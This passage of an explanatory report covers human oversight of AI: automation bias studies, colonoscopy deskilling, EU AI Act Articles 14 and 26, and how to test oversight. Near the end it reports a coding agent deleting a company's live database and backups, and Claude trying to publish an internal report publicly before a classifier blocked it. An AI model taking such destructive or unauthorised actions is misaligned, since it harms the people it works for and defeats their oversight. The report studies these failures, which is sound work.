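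The experiment differs greatly from a real hiring decision, where a recruiter would have a CV, might meet the applicant, and would have to work with the person afterwards. In follow-up workshops, participants questioned the choice of characteristics and how the AI presented its advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results support that conclusion, but they are a poor guide to how often recruiters overrule AI systems in real companies.

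### Following wrong advice on a mammogram

Other professionals do follow an AI system when they shouldn't. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' data-protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a 2023 study in the journal Radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using an AI system that suggested a category on the standard scale for breast images. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

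This is clearer evidence of automation bias than a high approval rate, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. The radiologists also had the image and the training to read it, so they could have reached the right answer without the AI.

EDPS suggests that people with formal authority to overrule a system may still not do so because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to question a complicated calculation. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, made a similar point about doctors in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). A doctor who overrules the AI and is wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can look safer, and having more time to decide does not reduce that risk.

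Evidence from real decisions is harder to interpret. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a system that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. According to EDPS, officers often followed its recommendation, although the decision was theirs. As with permission prompts, frequent agreement alone does not show automation bias, because many of the forecasts may have been correct.

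### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

An overseer also needs enough skill to recognise a mistake, and Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills they stopped practising. Some of the most direct evidence on whether professionals lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyse the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors judge the quality of their work partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

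Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, whether a doctor had the AI's help depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

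Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The study, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, was observational. Later patients were randomised to have AI assistance or not, but the comparison between before and after was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, a trend over time, or some unmeasured difference between the patients could still explain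 part of the drop.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised further objections in comments published by Science Media Centre España. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The centres may also have changed how they worked in ways the study did not measure. And three months seems a very short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years, so Osmani suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

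That last suggestion fits the facts well. A doctor who gets used to a box appearing around each growth may search less actively, and may not fully resume the old habit when the box is absent. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk, who was surprised by the result, also suspected that overreliance on the AI was partly responsible. An eye-tracking study gives this some support, as doctors moved their eyes less when using such a system.

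The harm to patients is uncertain too. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most for cancer, per examination in both periods. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest the doctors were mainly missing less dangerous growths.

### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

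| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some doctors improved, but six of the 13 did worse at the end than at the start.

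Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If AI weakens a doctor's habit of searching, the habit may come back once the AI is gone for good. That would make permanent skill loss less of a worry, but hospitals that adopt AI don't usually plan to remove it. The Polish study better indicates what would happen if the system suddenly failed.

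The difference has other possible explanations. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian study excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so if the Polish doctors were mostly missing small adenomas, a similar loss in Norway would not have shown up. Every Norwegian doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill, especially among the beginners. Three of the beginners performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

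A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial in *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, though doctors also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. Together, the studies give reasonable grounds to worry about doctors' attention when the AI is off, but much weaker grounds to think that they forget how to find adenomas.

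### When a person and an AI system do better together

AI clearly helps some doctors. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The benefit is less consistent in everyday practice, as the experienced Norwegians' results suggest. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of this research, also mentions a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps with AI, and removing them may do nothing to prevent cancer.

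This arrangement favours good teamwork because the doctor can immediately examine and judge any spot the AI marks, and can still find a growth the AI misses if they keep searching. But these trials compare doctors using AI with doctors working alone. They do not show that doctors using AI do better than the AI by itself, since the AI cannot perform a colonoscopy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, using 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text. The AI systems in those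 experiments are now old, but the Joint Research Centre's lending results follow the same pattern. The AI chose better borrowers than the professionals did, but nearly all of that advantage disappeared once the professionals had the final say.

A simple calculation shows why a better AI system is harder to improve on. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly rejects 6% of its correct decisions. This is roughly how people performed in Yan's experiment with an AI assistant, when they approved or blocked every action. For 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the results would be:

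| AI's mistakes before review | Mistakes the reviewer corrects | Mistakes the reviewer adds | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 42 | 162 |
| 50 | 30 | 57 | 77 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the poor system's mistakes but increases the good system's by 50%. Review reduces mistakes only when the AI's error rate is above about 9%. In practice that threshold would probably be higher, because people tend to miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare.

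The calculation gives all mistakes equal weight, which is often wrong. If a missed mistake deletes a company's database and an unnecessary refusal wastes two minutes, the reviewer is worth having even for the better system. Refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it is more serious than a two-minute delay, so a reviewer's false alarms should count for much more in lending.

There is little evidence that reviewers reliably catch an AI system's errors. Yan's participants did comparatively well, but they had the advantage of knowing what they wanted the assistant to do. The radiologists did badly when the AI was wrong, even though they had years of training and could see the image themselves. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a review, describes how doctors using accurate systems both accept wrong recommendations and dismiss correct alerts.

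### Why more time does not fix these problems

The failure that drivers and office workers most clearly share is following the AI's advice. Volvo's test drivers saw the object but left the car to deal with it, much as the radiologists had the image but accepted the wrong category. More time would help only if the person used it to reach their own view. An employer can require this in an office by hiding the AI's advice until the person has recorded a judgement, whereas a car can't hide its steering from the driver. Hiding the advice could also reduce anchoring, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as people being more willing to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

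A lack of independent information is mainly a problem in offices. The Joint Research Centre's researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the AI systems the same six characteristics of each applicant, so extra time would not have given a recruiter any information that the system had not already used. The professionals believed that their real value was in judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly calls human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. That is plausible if the loan officer can phone the applicant or ask for another document, but nobody in the experiment could do so.

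A driver usually has independent information because they can see the road through the windscreen, including things the car's sensors have missed. But they often don't know what the car is about to do. A remote worker who sees the street only through a robotaxi's cameras is more like the loan officer.

Overriding automation for bad reasons matters much less in a car than in hiring. A nervous driver may switch off automation that was working well, but a competent person then drives the car, which is usually safe enough. The driver also shares the danger and so has a strong reason to choose well. A recruiter who overrules a fair recommendation because of an applicant's nationality would be no fairer with more time, and the decision harms the applicant, who may never find out why it was made.

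## The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did a simplified version of a job that European law will soon require. The EU's AI Act classes hiring and lending as high-risk uses of AI. Article 14 requires the companies that make high-risk systems, called providers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to suitable people. There is no agreed way to tell whether a particular arrangement counts as effective oversight.

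### The five paragraphs of Article 14

Under the basic duty in the first paragraph of Article 14, providers must design a high-risk AI system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in any misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. This applies in particular to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, documentation and accuracy. Meeting those requirements first is sensible, but it leaves the overseer with whatever the designers could not fix, which was Bainbridge's complaint about automated plants.

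Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a system that ranks job applicants, the provider might build in a screen showing what lowered each applicant's score, or specify that the deployer limit how many rankings one recruiter reviews in a day.

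The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it, for example with a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state

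Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions for effective oversight in this list. Understanding the system and interpreting its output give the overseer epistemic access. The power to override and stop the system reflects causal power and self-control. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent because the law regulates people's actions rather than their motives.

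Article 14's list seems to cover the overseer's self-control least well. A stop button doesn't help an overseer whose mind has wandered, and the list doesn't limit how long or how dull the job may be. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list covers the system's output but not its input. A loan officer may understand a risk score without knowing that the system calculated it from the wrong person's income.

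The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person missed 40% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, only 16% would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because a face that misleads one person may well mislead the other.

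EU or national law can waive the second-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the waiver may remove the check where it matters most.

### The deployer's duty to choose and support the overseer

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Authority helps give the overseer causal power. "Support" is vaguer and could reasonably include enough time to examine each case, but the article does not mention time.

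Article 14 also does not mention conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview and also make sure that the selection is fair. If correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to leave the ranking alone. Training would not remove that conflict, but giving the oversight to someone else might.

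The EU has relaxed a more general training duty in the Act. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. The stricter wording on overseers in Article 26 has not changed.

### Which systems fall under the duty

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that these make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. Some are regulated products, such as certain medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others serve purposes listed in an annex to the Act, including some in education, employment, credit scoring and public services.

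Many general-purpose agents therefore fall outside the duty. Writing code is not on the list, so even if Article 14 had already applied, Anthropic would not have had to satisfy it before replacing most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. People who use an agent only for private purposes are not deployers.

An agent can become high-risk through the job someone gives it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) says that a company that creates an agent to sift CVs may become a provider. The company would then have to design effective oversight for an agent built largely by another company. The original maker must normally share documentation and known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that ignored this restriction could have to design oversight without knowing much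 about how the agent fails.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person is part of the process, so a company cannot avoid the Act by hiring someone to click "approve". The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* adds that human oversight is a condition of complying with the rules.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify another way providers can avoid the oversight duty. A provider can exempt a system from the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority reviews the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale. If people then rely on the system more than the provider intended, Article 14 offers no protection, because it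 applies only to high-risk systems.

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which belong to a group of products whose own safety laws are supposed to include matching requirements. The EU moved machinery into the same group in 2026.

### A later start and little guidance

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

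| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting Article 14. The exemption may be limited in practice because software changes often, but it gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning a poor interface.

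The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one can presume that it complies with the law. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (July 2026) described the delay as giving the European standards bodies time to publish the standards.

The European Commission has also promised guidelines for 2026, including one set on the requirements for high-risk systems and another on the duties of providers and deployers (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). But the drafts it released on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, dealt with which systems count as high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The consultation on them ran until 23 June (Management Solutions, 2026,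 *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) left the requirements themselves to later documents. They also noted that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In December 2026, a year before the first deadline, providers seem to have little guidance on what effective oversight means beyond the text of Article 14.

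### Ben Green's case against oversight mandates

Better guidance would not satisfy critics who think such duties are a mistake. Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world for his article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. His main objection is that people cannot do what the policies require. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones, and there is little evidence that a person and a system together reliably make better decisions than either alone.

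Green also objects that the policies do harm. A government office can adopt a flawed system more easily if it can point to an official who checks the results. When the system fails, the office and the vendor can then blame that official, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green proposes that institutions take over more of the oversight and that nobody rely on human overseers without evidence that they can do the job.

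The experiments on recruiters, radiologists and coding agents support much of the first objection, but oversight doesn't always fail. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed every action blocked most of the unwanted ones. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and research on designs that make better use of people. In one such design, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate.

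The claim that oversight legitimises flawed systems is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an office would have done without an overseer to point to. But Arizona did something similar when it accepted an operator's presence as a safeguard in Uber's test cars. Under the draft guidelines on classification, a company cannot use an overseer to escape the rules for high-risk systems, but it could still use one to reassure the public.

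### The reply that Article 14 is a duty to design

Article 14 puts the burden of oversight first on the provider, whereas a rule that tells an official to check a computer's output puts it on the official. Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" as setting a minimum level that the oversight measures must reach. On this reading, a provider has broken the law if suitable, well-supported people cannot oversee its system, however hard they try. Green's evidence would then count against particular products but would not be a reason to drop the duty. The Act's other requirements still apply, so the provider cannot excuse an inaccurate system by saying that a person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

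This reply is good in principle, but it depends on somebody checking whether oversight works. If a regulator accepts a training certificate and a photograph of the stop button as proof, the duty will produce the false reassurance that Green describes. Sterz and colleagues worry that a provider may follow an official standard and still lose in court, because the court has to decide whether the oversight was effective in that particular case. They offer their four conditions as a definition that courts and standards bodies could use.

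Their conditions would make the duty clearer but would not by themselves make it measurable. A court would still have to decide how much a recruiter needs to know. Langer and colleagues warn against leaving such questions open for too long. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that its own was the best available.

### Awareness of automation bias

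The list of abilities in Article 14 includes remaining "aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It appeared in the Commission's first draft in 2021, and the legislative history does not explain why lawmakers named only this bias.

Because the provision does not require overseers to be free of automation bias, a provider could read it as a duty to notify and add a warning to the manual against trusting the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that does not change users' behaviour does not make it effective. They argue that providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. Their reading fits the article's purpose better, but no court has confirmed it. In the Volvo experiments, many drivers who had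 read or heard about the car's limits still waited for it to brake, which suggests that a warning may achieve little.

The duty also falls on the provider, which has less control over automation bias than the deployer does. According to research that Laux and Ruschemeier cite, people are more prone to automation bias when they are tired, overworked or poorly trained, and the design of the screen also matters. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls the working hours, workload and most of the training, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that each party has to deal with the causes it controls.

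Because Article 14 names only automation bias, a provider that wants to show it has tackled over-reliance might make its system express doubt constantly, which would encourage people to overrule it even when it is right. Those unnecessary corrections would harm the deployer, and might also harm an applicant who loses a fair decision. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment already ignored most of the AI's useful advice on lending, so a stronger warning about automation bias could have made their choices worse.

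### Proving that bias affected a decision

A rejected job applicant who claims that a recruiter simply followed the AI system can hardly prove it from one decision, because a careful recruiter might have reached the same result. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and that re-creating the recruiter's working conditions in an experiment would probably cost too much for a lawsuit. A standard test of a person's susceptibility to automation bias might be cheaper, but nobody has developed an accepted one, and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious bias predicts behaviour.

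Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the overseer's instructions and the system's records. For example, an expert could look at the time between decisions. Accepting 200 rankings at three-second intervals would be good evidence that a recruiter had not examined them. Slower decisions would be much weaker evidence of examination, since a recruiter can spend two minutes on an application and still defer to the score.

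The parties may also disagree about what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier work by Langer and others, in which a provider treats its hiring system as fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The selection fails the provider's test because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably conclude that such a small difference does not indicate bias. EU discrimination law does not require the overseer to use the provider's 80% threshold. A court would struggle to say that an overseer who accepted this selection had deferred to the system instead of using their own judgement.

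Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), deals more directly with how far a machine determined the result. It restricts decisions made solely by automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice considered whether a loan decision depended decisively on an automated score. If it did, the restriction could apply even though a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

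### Four questions from driving

The driving cases suggest four things to look for in a rule on oversight. One is whether it sets a **response time**. Article 14 does not, whereas the UN rules for automated lane keeping give a driver at least ten seconds before the car starts an emergency stop. A single figure would not suit a law that covers both loan applications and medical devices, but the Act could have required each provider to state how long an overseer has to act and to show that people can act within that time. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure removes a person's causal power if they have only a split second to override an output. Article 14 probably rules out such a design, but only through its general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

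Another is a **measured detection rate**, the share of the system's errors that overseers catch. The Act doesn't require one. Providers must document how accurate their system is, including for particular groups of people, but they don't have to document how accurate its overseers are. A hospital could therefore learn from the manual that a system misreads 5% of scans, but not whether doctors using it catch most of those mistakes or hardly any, although both figures would affect the patient.

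The Act only partly provides a **safe default when the overseer fails**. A stop procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, but somebody has to start it. Article 14 does not require the system to detect that its overseer has fallen asleep, left the room or approved everything for an hour. The rule on biometric identification provides a better default, because the deployer may not act on a match until two people have confirmed it. This prevents action when the overseers are absent, but they could still confirm a wrong match through carelessness.

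Doing nothing would not suit every system as a default. An unanswered loan application leaves the applicant without money, and a medical device may be more dangerous when it stops. Providers would have to choose the default for each system, and the Act's separate requirements on risk management and robustness may push them to do so.

The last is **protection for an overseer who was set up to fail**. The Act penalises the companies and public bodies that make, supply or use AI systems, not a recruiter who misses a discriminatory ranking. But it does not protect the recruiter from dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution under other laws. Articles 14 and 26 contain nothing like Britain's planned immunity for the user of a self-driving car.

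Article 26 may still indirectly help an overseer whose employer blames them for a failure. The overseer could argue that the employer had not provided the training, authority or support that the law requires. This argument would be much stronger than the one Uber's operator had after the Tempe crash, because no comparable duty applied to Uber. But the overseer would need evidence of the working conditions, and the employer holds most of it.

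### Testing oversight with a checklist

Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to fall between a simple checklist and a full experiment. Their three sample checklist items cover training, the stop button and awareness of automation bias. The table extends their idea to every ability listed in Article 14 and gives a possible measurement for each.

| Ability | Checklist item | Experimental measurement |
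|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | The overseer has had training on its limits | Share of planted faults the overseer notices |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Someone has told the overseer about it | Extra mistakes the overseer makes when the system's advice is wrong |
| Interpret the output | The manual explains the scores | Share of outputs the overseer explains correctly |
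| Override the output | The screen has an override function | Share of wrong outputs, and of correct ones, that the overseer overrides |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | Time from the start of a fault to a safe halt |

An auditor can complete a checklist from documents, interviews and a look at the screen. This costs little and requires no expertise in experiments, which matters for small companies without a compliance department. Companies can also use the checklist to see beforehand what they have to do.

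But a checklist can show that safeguards exist without showing that they work. Uber would have scored well on most of these items before the crash in Tempe, because its operator was trained and could take control. An auditor could add items on working hours, phone use and the number of people in the car, which would have exposed some of Uber's failings. Langer and colleagues warn that there is no natural point at which to stop adding items. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether a failure should trigger a new one.

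Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Psychologists could then maintain an up-to-date checklist of known causes of bias. That would improve the questions, although much of the research is unsettled.

### Testing oversight with an experiment

In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded how many of its errors the overseers noticed and whether they intervened correctly. Langer and colleagues also suggest comparing designs, such as two ways of explaining a score, to see which helps overseers more. Experiments by Volvo, Anthropic and the Joint Research Centre show that such tests are possible and can produce surprising results.

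These tests are also expensive. Langer and colleagues point out that a company would need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction to design and interpret the study. It might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. A reliable answer may take several studies. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing every oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on all high-risk systems.

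A rough calculation shows why testing human oversight can take so much work. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 96 errors. If a real system makes one error in 100 cases, a realistic test needs about 9,600 cases, which would take 320 hours to review at two minutes each. Researchers could cut this to 32 hours by putting an error in every tenth case, but people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the test would probably overstate how well overseers detect errors. A real study would also need more cases than this, because the calculation treats every result as independent, and results from the same reviewer are not.

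Planting the errors in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with breast scans, would take less extra time, since the overseers have to review the other cases anyway. Reviewing the 96 extra cases would take only about three hours. An employer could add invented job applicants with deliberately wrong scores, provided it removed them before anyone sent invitations. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, including those nobody has discovered yet, which is difficult.

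Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. It would make more sense to base that choice on the possible harm, because a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. The cost also looks more reasonable if the provider pays for the main experiment. Spread over 500 employers that buy the same hiring system, 320 hours comes to less than 40 minutes each. The experiment would show whether people can oversee the system under decent conditions, but not whether a particular employer's overworked staff do so.

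Large employers could measure how well their overseers detect rare errors by planting some. A small firm that reviews 500 applicants a year would need about 19 years to get through 9,600 cases, so it could not measure this with any precision. For such firms, the best available test may be a checklist of working conditions together with the provider's results.

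## Where supervising AI work differs from supervising a car

Lessons about response times and safe defaults apply to an AI overseer only as far as the job resembles a driver's. The two jobs differ in six ways that affect whether a person can notice a failure, judge it and act. Differences in time and reversibility mostly make the AI overseer's job easier, while the other four mostly make it harder.

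### Time to review

A driver has to deal with a hazard while the car is moving towards it, and on Volvo's test track drivers had about three seconds. Much AI work can wait until someone has time to review it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started a coding agent at 10 pm and let it run until 5 am. In the morning he had three pull requests, or proposed code changes. He could read them that day or the following week, because a pull request normally changes nothing until someone accepts it. An agent can also usually pause partway through a task, whereas a car that stops on a motorway becomes a hazard.

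However, an agent may act during a task before anyone can review what it is doing. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jer Crane (Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent made a single call to the company's cloud provider, whose system Crane said required no confirmation (TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). Someone watching the screen would have had little chance of stopping the deletion once the agent had sent that call.

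Claude Code users have usually had frequent chances to look at its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, it asked a question, or the user interrupted. But Anthropic measured this before it made auto mode the default, and Vorwerck writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

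Extra time therefore makes oversight easier when the system holds its output until a person has checked it. An agent that acts directly on live systems can leave its overseer less time than a driver has. Even overseers who have extra time may use it poorly, as the radiologists and recruiters did.

### Undoing a mistake

A driver can correct a small drift in the steering but cannot undo a collision. A programmer can usually undo a bad code change by going back to the previous version, and an editor can do the same with a draft.

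Most actions that AI agents take seem to be reversible. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions agents take through software, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand.

If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they occurred at random, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. They probably cluster in certain jobs, so many coding tasks would include none, while an agent that answers customers would take them constantly. Most irreversible actions are also harmless. Most emails to customers, for example, are fine.

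The possible damage varies widely. When Anthropic graded harmful actions in Claude Code from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but leaks are especially hard to repair because people can't be made to forget what they have read. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the auto mode classifier blocked the attempt.

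Whether an action is reversible can depend on arrangements that the overseer doesn't know about. PocketOS had backups, but TechSpot reports that they were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command removed both. The company recovered its data two days later, according to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*. In the meantime, some rental firms could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described a television production's loss of a finished season. That loss may have been permanent, but the report needs confirmation.

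Overseeing AI work is generally easier than supervising a car because a missed mistake can often be undone, and fixing it takes only time. But a person supervising an agent may think a deletion is recoverable and later discover that it isn't, whereas every driver knows that a collision can't be undone.

### Errors that look right

Anyone who looks at a garbage bag in the road can see that the car should not hit it. The Volvo drivers who crashed knew the bag was in the way but misjudged what the car would do. They learned of their mistake within seconds.

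Mistakes in AI work can stay hidden for much longer than mistakes in driving. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, which compares cases from road vehicles, aviation and social care, uses the example of an automated light railway. It is fairly easy to see where a train has gone wrong, but much harder to discover that the system charges certain passengers higher fares. Each of those passengers sees only one price, which doesn't look wrong on its own.

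One of the paper's real cases shows how an overseer can check every result on a list and still miss an error. A local authority in England introduced a system that searched social workers' notes for signs that an older person was likely to fall. Staff then phoned the people it identified and offered help, such as exercise classes. The project team considered having a practitioner review each person on the list, or just removing anyone ineligible, such as people already in residential care. Neither check would find high-risk people the system had left off. To find those people, someone would have to read the notes of everybody else, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

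AI-generated text and code can also look convincing to someone who does read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. In another study they cite, experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program, and they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

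Tasks with a measurable result can be exceptions. Nuro's overnight agents, for example, work on tasks such as reducing a program's memory use. An engineer can measure the memory use without following every step the agent took, but must still check that the program works as before. Where a quick, independent test exists, an AI system's mistakes may be easier to see than a hazard on a dark road. Without one, this difference makes oversight harder, and paying closer attention may not help.

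### Knowing less than the system

Nearly everyone who supervises a car has passed a driving test. They may drive less smoothly than the car, but they can tell when it is heading for a parked truck.

An AI overseer may not be able to do the task at all. Someone who asks an AI system to explain a lease usually can't tell whether the explanation is legally correct. Experts can have the same problem just outside their own field. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced software developer who relies too much on an agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language.

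People can sometimes oversee work well without the expertise to do it themselves, because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A person who couldn't write a program to sort a list can still see whether the list is in order. Users also know what they wanted, which often matters more than technical skill. But neither advantage helps a non-expert spot a hidden security flaw or a persuasive but wrong legal argument.

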